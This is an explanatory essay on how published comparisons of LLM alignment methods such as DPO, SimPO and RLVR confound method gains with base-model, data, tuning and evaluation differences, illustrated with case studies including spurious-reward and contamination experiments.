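# Separating alignment method gains from base model differences in published comparisons

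## What a comparison of alignment methods is meant to measure

An alignment method is a procedure that developers apply to a language model after pretraining to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, avoid stating falsehoods and otherwise behave as people want. The usual evidence for a new method is a table in which it scores higher than older ones on a set of tests. But each score measures a finished model, and it depends on the alignment method, the model the method started from, the training data and how the researchers ran the test. If more than one of these differs between two rows, readers can't tell from the gap in scores how much the method contributed.

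### How developers make a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Researchers call the result a base model. It has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a base model that, when asked for the capital of France, produces further questions about Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually followed another in its training text.

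Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses, which teaches it to answer prompts.

Many recipes continue with preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one of each pair as better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards responses that the reward model rates highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, uses a single loss on the pairs, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert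 describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a longer loop of feedback and training. This interchangeability makes a fair test possible, because researchers can replace one optimiser with another and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

The other common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing a number with the correct answer or running code against its tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes RLVR as replacing the learned reward model used in RLHF with "a deterministic rule-based verifier".

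Developers run the stages in different orders. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then one more alignment stage. Verma writes that DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice.

A method often starts from weights that other methods have already changed. It helps to call those weights the starting checkpoint, to distinguish them from the base model. Papers use "base model" loosely. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) names Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B as its base models, but its preference optimisation starts from versions of them already fine-tuned on a set of chat dialogues. In the Olmo 3 family of open models, the "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, and the "Instruct" models, which answer directly,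 descend from the same base model. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that SFT for the Instruct line started from the weights that SFT for the Think line had produced, so the two lines have different starting checkpoints.

Even a true base model may already have learned some of what post-training is supposed to teach. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens, between pretraining and post-training, that deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. A method applied to such a model has less left to teach than one applied to a model trained only on web pages.

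### How researchers score it

Most papers report three kinds of measurement. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that the model gets right. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a person or, far more often, a judge prefers the model's response to another model's. A judge is a language model that grades responses or picks the better of two, and its biases can change the win rate. Rates of harmful or dishonest behaviour come from tests in which researchers send the model dangerous requests and count how many it fulfils, or ask questions that invite a popular misconception and count the false answers. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on dangerous requests, so that score means little without a count of refusals to harmless requests.

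These numbers can move in different directions. Ettinger and colleagues published scores for their 7-billion-parameter Think model after each stage of post-training, each the mean of three runs:

| After stage | MATH (competition problems) | IFEval (checkable instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, corrected for length) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 94.4 | 77.9 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
| DPO | 92.4 | 75.9 | 50.6 | 67.7 |
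| Reinforcement learning | 95.1 | 88.2 | 52.1 | 70.7 |

The DPO stage raised the win rate by 6.7 points and lowered the score on each of the first two tests by 2 points. Reinforcement learning then added 12.3 points on instruction following and only 1.5 on the win rate. The table measures how much each stage changed the scores in this particular sequence. It can't show whether DPO is the better method for improving judged win rates or reinforcement learning the better one for instruction following, because each stage started from the model the previous stage produced and used its own training data.

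The scores also depend on how the testers ran the tests. For this suite, the Olmo team let the model write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). Scores also vary with the harness, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) kept the weights, questions and decoding settings fixed and found that the same model's accuracy varied across 26 harness configurations.

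### The method's effect, written down

All of this fits in one line of notation. Let

score = S(c, m, d, e)

where c is the starting checkpoint, m the method, d the training data and e the evaluation settings (the questions, the prompt format, the decoding settings, the judge). Training also involves chance, so read S as the average over many repeats of the same training run. The effect of a new method M relative to an old method N is then

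S(c, M, d, e) − S(c, N, d, e)

with the same c, d and e in both terms.

This is a special case of a definition in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), which treats research on large models as a problem of causal inference. A training recipe is every controllable part of how developers train a model. The effect of changing one thing in a recipe is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for that recipe. The paper calls this the *recipe-specific* treatment effect. It doesn't tell us what the same change would do to another recipe. In the notation above, the effect of M is defined for a particular c, d and e, and we can speak of it without specifying them only if someone shows that it is about the same whatever they are.

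Holding the data d fixed is hard because SFT needs example responses, DPO needs preference pairs, and RLVR needs problems with checkable answers. One dataset often can't serve all three. In that case researchers are comparing each method combined with its data, and any gain belongs to the combination. When two methods take the same kind of data, the effects of method and data can be separated. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the standard DPO loss and changes only which preference pairs go into it, so any gain over ordinary DPO comes from the data, and the paper claims only that. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) takes its DPO results from publicly released models whose preference data may differ from the data behind the new method. It describes the comparison as matched only in evaluation, so e is the same but d may vary.

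### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two base models, B1 and the stronger B2, and two alignment methods, an old one, N, and a new one, M. Data and evaluation settings are the same throughout, and each method starts directly from the base model.

| | B1 | B2 | Gain from the better base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method N | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| New method M | 53 | 62 | 9 |
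| Gain from the new method | 3 | 4 | |

Suppose a research team trains M on B2, because B2 is the best model available this year, and copies the score for N from an older paper that used B1. The team reports 62 for M against 50 for N, a gain of 12 points. But M adds only 3 points on B1 and 4 on B2, so most of the gain came from the base model. Readers couldn't work this out from the two scores alone, which are also compatible with M adding 12 points, adding none, or making things worse.

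How much of the 12-point gain is credited to the method depends on whether the base or the method is changed first. Changing the base first raises the score from 50 to 58, and changing the method then raises it to 62, which credits 8 points to the base and 4 to the method. Changing the method first raises the score from 50 to 53, and changing the base then raises it to 62, which credits 3 points to the method and 9 to the base. Both splits are arithmetically correct. They differ because M gains 4 points on B2 but only 3 on B1, and the extra point appears only when the better base and the new method are combined. When a method's gain is larger on one base model than on another, the difference is called an interaction. If M had scored 61 on B2, there would be no interaction, and both orders would credit 8 points to the base and 3 to the method.

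Other fields face the same problem. Bank analysts, for instance, need to explain why this quarter's forecast differs from the last one when several inputs have changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that changing the inputs one at a time splits the gap exactly in any order, but that the amounts depend on the order. It recommends averaging over all orders (the Shapley value, from game theory), which in the example would give 3.5 points to the method and 8.5 to the base. Another approach is to report the interaction separately, giving 8 points to the base, 3 to the method and 1 to the two together. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defends this approach by analogy with instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last.

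*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), on the statistics of gaps between groups, points out that when the two orders give answers of opposite sign, averaging them loses information about how large each was. If M scored 55 on B2 in the invented table instead of 62, the new method would gain 3 points on B1 and lose 3 on B2. Its average contribution would be zero, which describes neither base. The team that compares M on B2 with N on B1 would still report a gain of 5. For crediting a method, it seems better to print all four cells instead of splitting the gap, so that readers can see the gain on each base.

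Interactions are common enough to worry about, though some of the cleaner measurements come from pretraining rather than alignment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing power each of several improvements to small language models saved. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate savings. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five design changes in a model with about 51 million parameters. One of them, a gate on the attention layers, lowered the model's prediction error (its loss) by 0.019 when it was the only change, so a paper with only that experiment would have recommended the gate. Averaged over 16 combinations with the other changes, however, the gate raised the loss by 0.0018, too little to distinguish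 from noise.

### Three claims that papers run together

"This model is better" is a claim about two finished sets of weights. It requires both models to take the same test under the same settings, with enough questions that luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gap. The base models can differ, because someone choosing a model to deploy may not care where its quality came from. For that person, 62 against 50 is good evidence. Picking the top entry from a long leaderboard requires more care. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that even when every entry's score is unbiased, picking the highest score favours entries that got lucky, and the error bar on any single model doesn't capture this.

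The claim "this method is better on this base" is about one column of the four-cell table. It needs a same-base comparison, in which every method starts from the same checkpoint, with the same evaluation settings and, as far as the methods allow, the same data. It also needs several training runs of each method, because one run of each compares only two models. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) showed this in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* by comparing a method with itself. They trained one neural network for labelling words in text many thousands of times, changing only the random numbers, and divided the results between two imaginary "approaches". A standard significance test at the 5% level, applied to one model from each side, found a significant difference in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. The models in those pairs really did differ,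 but it would be a mistake to conclude that the approaches did. Reimers and Gurevych give published examples of this mistake, including one by the organisers of a 2017 language-processing contest, who called the winning team's model "the best overall system".

One of the first two claims can also be true when the other is false, because a better method on a weak base can produce a worse model than an older method on a strong base. In the original table, M is the better method on both bases, but M on B1 scores 53, while the old method on B2 scores 58.

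Showing that a method is better in general requires same-base comparisons on base models of different sizes and from different developers, with results reported for each one, including any on which the method loses. König and colleagues treat this as a question of external validity, which is whether an effect found with one recipe holds for another. They cite cases where it doesn't, such as conclusions about which training data to select that reverse when other training settings change. Averaging results across many model families makes the estimate more precise but can hide such a reversal, so the claim has to state which range of base models it covers. Gains of 3 on B1 and 4 on B2 support a claim about those two models if there are enough training runs. They are a reason to try the method on a third base model, but measuring its gain there requires training both M and N on that model.

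## How alignment papers set up their comparisons

Researchers who propose an alignment method have to decide which other methods to compare it with, which checkpoint each one starts from, and whether to train the comparison models themselves. Nine papers published between 2022 and 2026 show how much these decisions vary. The sample was chosen to include four older papers that shaped later practice and five recent ones with contrasting designs, so it can't be used to estimate how common any practice is in the field.

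### Rivals built on other base models

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They applied SFT and then RLHF to three sizes of the base model GPT-3, and paid people to compare the outputs. In the best-known result, people preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A comparison between different base models can still be convincing in a case like this, because the difference in size favours GPT-3 and so can't explain the result.

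The team also compared models of equal size. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions followed well. The team made two more baselines by fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of instruction data, which kept the base model fixed while the data changed. The comparison with plain SFT has a small mismatch because the SFT baseline shares InstructGPT's base model but isn't the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began. That checkpoint had gone through two epochs (passes over the data) of SFT, with some pretraining text mixed in, while the baseline had trained for 16 epochs.

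Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, compared finished chat models. They built their own from the base model Mistral 7B, using SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with responses that GPT-4 had graded. Their main table lists each model's size and alignment method next to its scores. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions out of 10, Zephyr (DPO) scored 7.34 and Xwin-LM 7B, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 6.19.

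The gap of 1.15 may not be due to DPO alone, because the two chat models learned from different data and started from different base models. Xwin-LM was built on Llama 2, and the DPO model on Mistral 7B, whose developers had reported that it beat even the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of DPO better because it uses Mistral 7B as the base throughout. Adding DPO after SFT raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares pairs of responses, from 85.65% to 86.07%, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

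Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) had a good reason to use different starting checkpoints in *ORPO*. ORPO merges SFT and preference optimisation into one stage, so it starts from a base model, while DPO normally starts from a model after SFT. In tests on small OPT models, they trained the competing methods themselves from the same base models. This compares the pipelines fairly but doesn't isolate the preference loss.

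The ORPO paper compared its larger models with models released by other teams. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO won 12.20% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr won 10.99%. Both start from the same base model, but Zephyr was also trained on UltraChat, and the best ORPO model used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The 1.2-point gap therefore reflects the full training recipes, not just the alignment methods.

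### SimPO's Base and Instruct setups

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives every method the same starting model, and several later papers reuse its setups. The Base setup applies SFT on UltraChat to Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, then trains each method from the resulting checkpoint on the same UltraFeedback pairs. ORPO doesn't need an SFT checkpoint, but the paper starts it from this one too and reports that it did better that way than from the base model.

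In the Instruct setup, every method starts from the chat model that Mistral or Meta released. The preference data also change. The chat model generates five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate ranking model selects the best and worst to form a pair.

Each setup fixes the checkpoint and the preference pairs, so a gap between two methods in the same setup comes from the methods, their settings or chance. Both the checkpoint and the pairs change between setups, so if a method gains more in Instruct than in Base, readers can't tell whether the stronger starting checkpoint or the pairs built from the model's own responses made the difference. The Base setup is easier to interpret because its SFT data are public, whereas the released chat models used in Instruct may already have learned from data much like the preference pairs.

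The two losses explain why tuning matters so much in these comparisons. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the probability under the frozen starting checkpoint, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher must choose β. SimPO drops the frozen model, divides by response length |y|, and asks for a margin γ between the two responses:

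−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

There are now two numbers to choose, and a bad choice can make the method perform much worse. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with SimPO on pairs of responses that were close in quality. The model's win rate was 3.2% with γ at 6 and 49.5% with γ at 1. Meng and colleagues searched over such settings, including the learning rate, for every method in their table and reported each method's best result. After this tuning, many DPO variants showed no consistent advantage over ordinary DPO.

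### Nine designs side by side

The recent papers all propose alternatives to DPO or SimPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces EXPO, whose losses handle the pull towards the starting model explicitly. Fan and colleagues' ξ-DPO replaces β and γ with a single margin derived from the training pairs. RMiPO, from *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), computes a separate γ for each pair from how much the prompt raises the probability of each response. TPO-S, from *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026), adds label smoothing to SimPO, so the loss gives a 5% weight to the possibility that a preference label is reversed.

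The fifth method, PALRS, involves no training. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, record a model's internal activations on preferred and rejected answers, take the average difference, and add it to the activations while the model generates text.

The table covers each paper's main comparison. For EXPO it covers the test on Llama 3 8B.

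| Paper | New method's start | Rivals' start | Rival scores | Training data | Tuning | Judge and decoding | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | GPT-3 after brief SFT | GPT-3, or GPT-3 after longer SFT | Own runs | Labellers' examples and rankings; FLAN or T0 for two rivals | Learning-rate searches | Human labellers | 95% intervals |
| Tunstall and colleagues (Zephyr) | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mostly other base models | Leaderboards and own tests | UltraChat and UltraFeedback; rivals' own data | Rivals were finished models | GPT-4 | Standard errors on AlpacaEval |
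| Hong and colleagues (ORPO) | Base models | Same base after SFT; released chat models | Own runs and leaderboard | Same pairs in small tests; released rivals' own data | ORPO's weight set per model; DPO's β fixed at 0.1 | Reward model, temperature 1.0; GPT-4 | Spread over three rounds in small tests |
| Meng and colleagues (SimPO) | SFT or chat checkpoint | Same | Own runs | Same pairs | Search for every method | GPT-4 Turbo; temperature 0.5 to 0.9 | Standard errors over prompts |
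| Hu and colleagues (EXPO) | SimPO's Llama 3 SFT checkpoint | Same | Own runs | Same pairs | Rivals' best settings from the SimPO paper | GPT-4 Turbo; temperature 0.9 | None in results table |
| La Cava and Tagarelli (PALRS) | Five released models, 1B to 8B | Same | Own runs | 100 pairs; rivals also 1,000 and 10,000 | Grid search for PALRS; fixed settings for rivals | Checkable answers | A 2% threshold for all scores |
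| Liao and colleagues (RMiPO) | Base and Instruct checkpoints | Same | Described as tuned; one row matches another paper | UltraFeedback | Ranges for rivals; fixed values for RMiPO | GPT-4 | None in results table |
| Fan and colleagues (ξ-DPO) | Three released chat models | Same | Unmarked, apart from one rerun | Four sets of pairs | Ranges for rivals; two candidates for ξ-DPO | GPT-4 Turbo | None in results table |
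| Xu and colleagues (TPO-S) | Three released models, 8B to 9B | Same | Own runs | Same pairs | Defaults for rivals; smoothing fixed in advance | Program checks instructions | Spread over five training seeds |

All five recent papers use shared starting checkpoints, which avoids the problem in Zephyr's main table. The remaining differences are mostly in the data, the tuning and the source of the rival methods' scores.

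Fan and colleagues' results show how much the data can matter. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method on two sets of preference pairs that differed mainly in the reward model used to rank the responses. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 40.2% with the weaker reward model and 51.9% with the stronger one. The best method on the weaker set, ξ-DPO, reached 47.1%. So DPO with better-ranked pairs beat every newer method trained on the weaker set, starting from the same checkpoint. A paper that trained its new method on the second set and the baselines on the first could report a large gain even if the new loss added nothing.

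The missing error bars matter too, because the leads are often small. On the weaker set, ξ-DPO's raw win rate was 39.1%, against 38.1% for AlphaDPO, an earlier variant of SimPO. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If each counts as a win or a loss, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. Both methods answered the same prompts, so the error on their difference could be smaller, but readers can't calculate it from the published scores.

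### Scores copied from another paper

Copying a score takes little effort, and sometimes it's the only option, but it's risky when the other scores in the table come from different test conditions.

Liao and colleagues write that they tuned each baseline extensively within its recommended range. Their table shares two starting models with Fan and colleagues' table, and both include AlphaDPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores for AlphaDPO are identical in both tables, at 32.3 length-corrected and 32.6 raw on Mistral 7B Instruct, and 46.6 and 38.1 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. But the length-corrected scores for DPO on Mistral differ, at 26.8 and 20.3. The scores for Llama 3 before any preference training also differ, with 26.0 in one table and 24.0 in the other.

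If two teams had trained and graded AlphaDPO independently, they would be very unlikely to match on all four figures while differing by 2 points on an untouched model. Most likely, at least one table took its AlphaDPO row from elsewhere. Fan and colleagues don't mark which competing methods they trained themselves, but their table leaves AlphaDPO's MT-Bench scores blank, as one would expect if the original source didn't report them.

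RMiPO scores 49.1 on Llama 3, 2.5 points above AlphaDPO's 46.6. If the AlphaDPO score came from a test on which the starting model got 24.0, then AlphaDPO gained 22.6 points and RMiPO, which started from 26.0, gained 23.1, so RMiPO's lead would shrink to half a point. Subtracting the starting scores is a crude correction, and RMiPO may still be better, but the raw gap in the table makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

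*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) annotated 769 machine translation papers published from 2010 to 2020. It found that recent papers tended to copy scores from earlier work and claim an improvement without confirming that the data and the scoring were the same. The study covers only translation papers, so it doesn't show how common this practice is in alignment papers.

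### The same checkpoint with borrowed settings

A team can train every rival method from the right checkpoint and still tune its own method much more thoroughly. In the clearest case, La Cava and Tagarelli ran a grid search for PALRS over layer, token position, steering strength and random seed, and reported the best configuration for each model and task. For DPO and SimPO, they used fixed settings based on guidance from NVIDIA, the TRL training library and the original implementations.

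Including the seed in the search is a particular problem because a seed mostly selects a lucky draw of 100 training pairs, whereas a layer is a design choice that someone could reuse. The rivals did get one advantage, since they were also trained on 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and only their best result was kept. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PALRS beat the better rival by 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and by 2% on OLMo 2 7B. La Cava and Tagarelli treat gains above 2% as significant because that is the average estimation error for the shortened benchmarks they used, but this threshold doesn't account for the search over seeds. The comparison with DPO and SimPO also covers only mathematics and coding, so it provides little evidence about which method would make a model safer or more honest. La Cava and Tagarelli also ran PALRS on five broader benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a test of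 truthfulness, but compared it only with the same models without steering, to check that steering did no harm.

Papers can borrow settings more carefully than this. For their Llama 3 test, Hu and colleagues took SimPO's published SFT checkpoint and trained DPO and IPO, another preference loss, with the best settings from the SimPO paper's search. Those settings were tuned for the same checkpoint and data, so they are much better than a generic default. But Hu and colleagues didn't have the resources to use the same batch size (the number of examples per training step), and the best learning rate often depends on it. They warn that their scores may not be comparable with earlier ones, both because of the batch size and because AlpacaEval had changed.

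EXPO's length-corrected win rate in that test was 20.32%, against 16.71% for DPO. The raw win rates were almost identical, at 14.64% and 14.62%, so nearly all of EXPO's advantage depends on the length correction.

Even a method with no settings in its loss needs a learning rate. SimPER, a preference method advertised as free of such settings, scored 24.3 on Mistral 7B Instruct when Fan and colleagues trained it with the learning rate they used for their other runs on that model. Liao and colleagues report a score of 37.8 for it. ξ-DPO scored 33.2, which is almost 9 points above the first SimPER score and more than 4 points below the second. The learning rate may explain the gap between the two SimPER scores, but the preference pairs or the test conditions may also have differed.

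### A search for every method, or for none

Meng and colleagues designed their SimPO comparison well, tuning each rival method on the same checkpoint and data. This makes it much less likely that a rival lost only because of a bad setting. But the searches differed in size. Liao and Fan both list ranges with three values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. A method with more attempts is more likely to find a setting that suits it, and also more likely to get a lucky score. A fixed budget of training runs per method would address the advantage from luck, though it might disadvantage methods that need more tuning.

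Xu and colleagues ran the competing methods at the default settings from the papers that introduced them and fixed the smoothing in TPO-S at 5% without tuning it. They trained each preference method with five seeds on each of three models and measured instruction following with IFEval, which needs no judge. TPO-S had the highest average on all three models. Its lead over SimPO was 2.6 points on one, 0.5 on another and 0.3 on the third, and they report that the smallest lead is within noise. They present TPO-S as a competitive option and don't claim a new state of the art.

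Default settings can still make a comparison unfair, because a setting chosen for one model may fail on another. ORPO scored 8 to 21 points below plain SFT on Xu and colleagues' three models, and on two of them its standard deviation across seeds was above 6 points. Its designers meant it for base models, but here it started from released models that had already gone through post-training. The result shows that ORPO at its default settings is a poor choice for these starting points, but it isn't enough to conclude that ORPO is a bad method.

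Their table also lets a reader examine the parts of TPO-S separately, because it has scores for DPO and SimPO, each with and without label smoothing. On average, smoothing raised SimPO's score by 1.1 points and lowered DPO's by 1.0. The effect of smoothing therefore depends on the method it is added to, and testing it only on SimPO would not have shown this. The gap between DPO and SimPO is harder to interpret, because SimPO drops the frozen reference model and also adds length normalisation and a margin.

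### Why the comparisons are unequal

Budget limits are much of the reason teams borrow settings or scores instead of tuning every competing method themselves. In Liao and colleagues' measurements, one SimPO run took about 6.2 hours on four data-centre GPUs. Trying all 24 combinations for one competing method on one starting checkpoint would take those GPUs about six days. That excludes any search over learning rates or repeats with new seeds. GPT-4 Turbo would then have to grade 805 responses from each trained model. A university budget can't cover this for ten competing methods and four checkpoints.

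Some papers compare their models with closed ones. Zephyr's main table includes GPT-4 and Claude 2, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can apply DPO to the base models behind them, so those rows show results for finished models and can't serve as a control for the method.

Reviewers probably add to the pressure. A paper looks incomplete without the best-known models in its table, and the easiest way to add them is to copy a leaderboard. This is harmless if researchers put the copied rows in a separate block and base their claim about the method on competing models they trained themselves. Tunstall and colleagues had both kinds of evidence for Zephyr, but they put the comparison with other companies' chat models in the main table and the test using the same base model in an ablation, a secondary experiment that removes one part of the recipe at a time.

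## Why one method gains different amounts on different base models

Even when methods are compared on the same base model, the size of a method's gain can depend on which base the researchers chose, because post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining. The clearest evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics problems, where researchers can deliberately corrupt the reward and measure the effect. This evidence covers only reasoning tasks, so we can't infer from it how large the same effects are in training for values or safety.

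### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of the gain from RLVR depends on the reward being right. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the Qwen 2.5 base model with extra training on mathematics. They trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of responses to each problem and each response i gets a reward r_i of 0 or 1. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage

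A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

and then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The team changed the reward and kept the algorithm and other training settings the same. The correct reward gave 1 for the right final answer. The majority-vote reward gave 1 for matching the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model. For the wrong-label reward, the team kept only the problems on which that most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched it. The format reward gave 1 to any response that put something in a box, as the prompt had asked, whether or not it was right. The random reward gave 1 with probability one half.

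Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The gains were:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

These figures come from the June 2025 paper, and Shao and colleagues repeat those for random and correct rewards in their February 2026 revision. Lambert, a co-author, had earlier reported lower gains of 15.8 for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

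Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A team that invented a useless reward and compared the trained model only with the untrained one could have reported a 20-point improvement.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models in the same way. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which was less reliable. The OLMo 2 models changed little with random, wrong-label and format rewards and gained clearly only from correct answers. The Llama 3 models mostly gained little from the broken rewards or got worse. The team also retested two published methods. One trains on unlabelled test questions, using the model's most common answer as the label, and the other trains on a single problem. Both did about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models but often gained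 nothing on the other families.

The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, rewards other than correct ones changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Habits already present in Qwen

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before any reinforcement learning. It couldn't run the code, so it had to write out the program's output itself. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for its answers in ordinary language. After training with any of the broken rewards, it used code in at least about 90% of answers. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model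 had switched from ordinary language to code.

That is only a correlation, so Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly. Forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training with a reward for the word "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models but had little effect on the other models.

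In the reverse experiment, the team rewarded a response only if it also avoided Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as one would expect. But the wrong-label reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500, so writing code can't fully explain the gains. The team suggests that training also strengthened other useful behaviors, such as not repeating the same text.

OLMo2-7B-SFT shows why the same reward can help one model and harm another. It wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of its answers in ordinary language. Format rewards alone made the model worse, but format rewards that also required responses to avoid Python improved it by 8.9 points. A "no code" reward would look helpful if tested only on OLMo and harmful if tested only on Qwen2.5-Math.

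### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen was trained on test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any question exactly. This is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

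To check whether memorisation caused the gains from random rewards, the team built a test that no model could have seen. Their program generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, each with five or ten calculation steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave no reliable gain. When the team rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

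The team concludes that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination (the presence of test questions in the training data) and not from Qwen's general strength in mathematics. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model. Their answers had so many decimals that the team had to replace the usual 0-or-1 reward with one that gave partial credit for close answers. The model was also much less confident at each step, with a typical token probability of about 0.5 on the ten-step problems, whereas it gave the right answers to MATH-500 a high probability from the start. So the results may differ because the model hadn't memorised the calculations, or because it wasn't good at them yet.

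It is also hard to tell memorised answers from learned habits. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on well-known problems with changed numbers, but stopped using code when the problem was retold as a different story. Lambert suggests that Qwen may have been trained on questions with the same wording but different numbers. A model trained that way would have learned a method for these particular questions without memorising their answers.

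### A bias in the training algorithm

Under random rewards, a response's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative regardless of its content, so the updates that raise and lower the response's probability should cancel out on average. A habit or memory in the base model doesn't explain why random rewards would strengthen anything.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested four algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and with correct ones. RLOO and REBEL, which stay close to the true gradient (the direction of change that would raise the expected reward), left the score flat with random rewards and raised it only with correct ones. GRPO and the older algorithm PPO changed the score a lot with random rewards, but did not always raise it. GRPO improved the model with one training seed and made it worse with another.

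The team then tested the algorithms on a problem without language or mathematics, a choice between two options with equal expected rewards. REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, showed no bias towards either option, but GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. There was nothing to memorise in this problem, so the drift must come from the algorithm.

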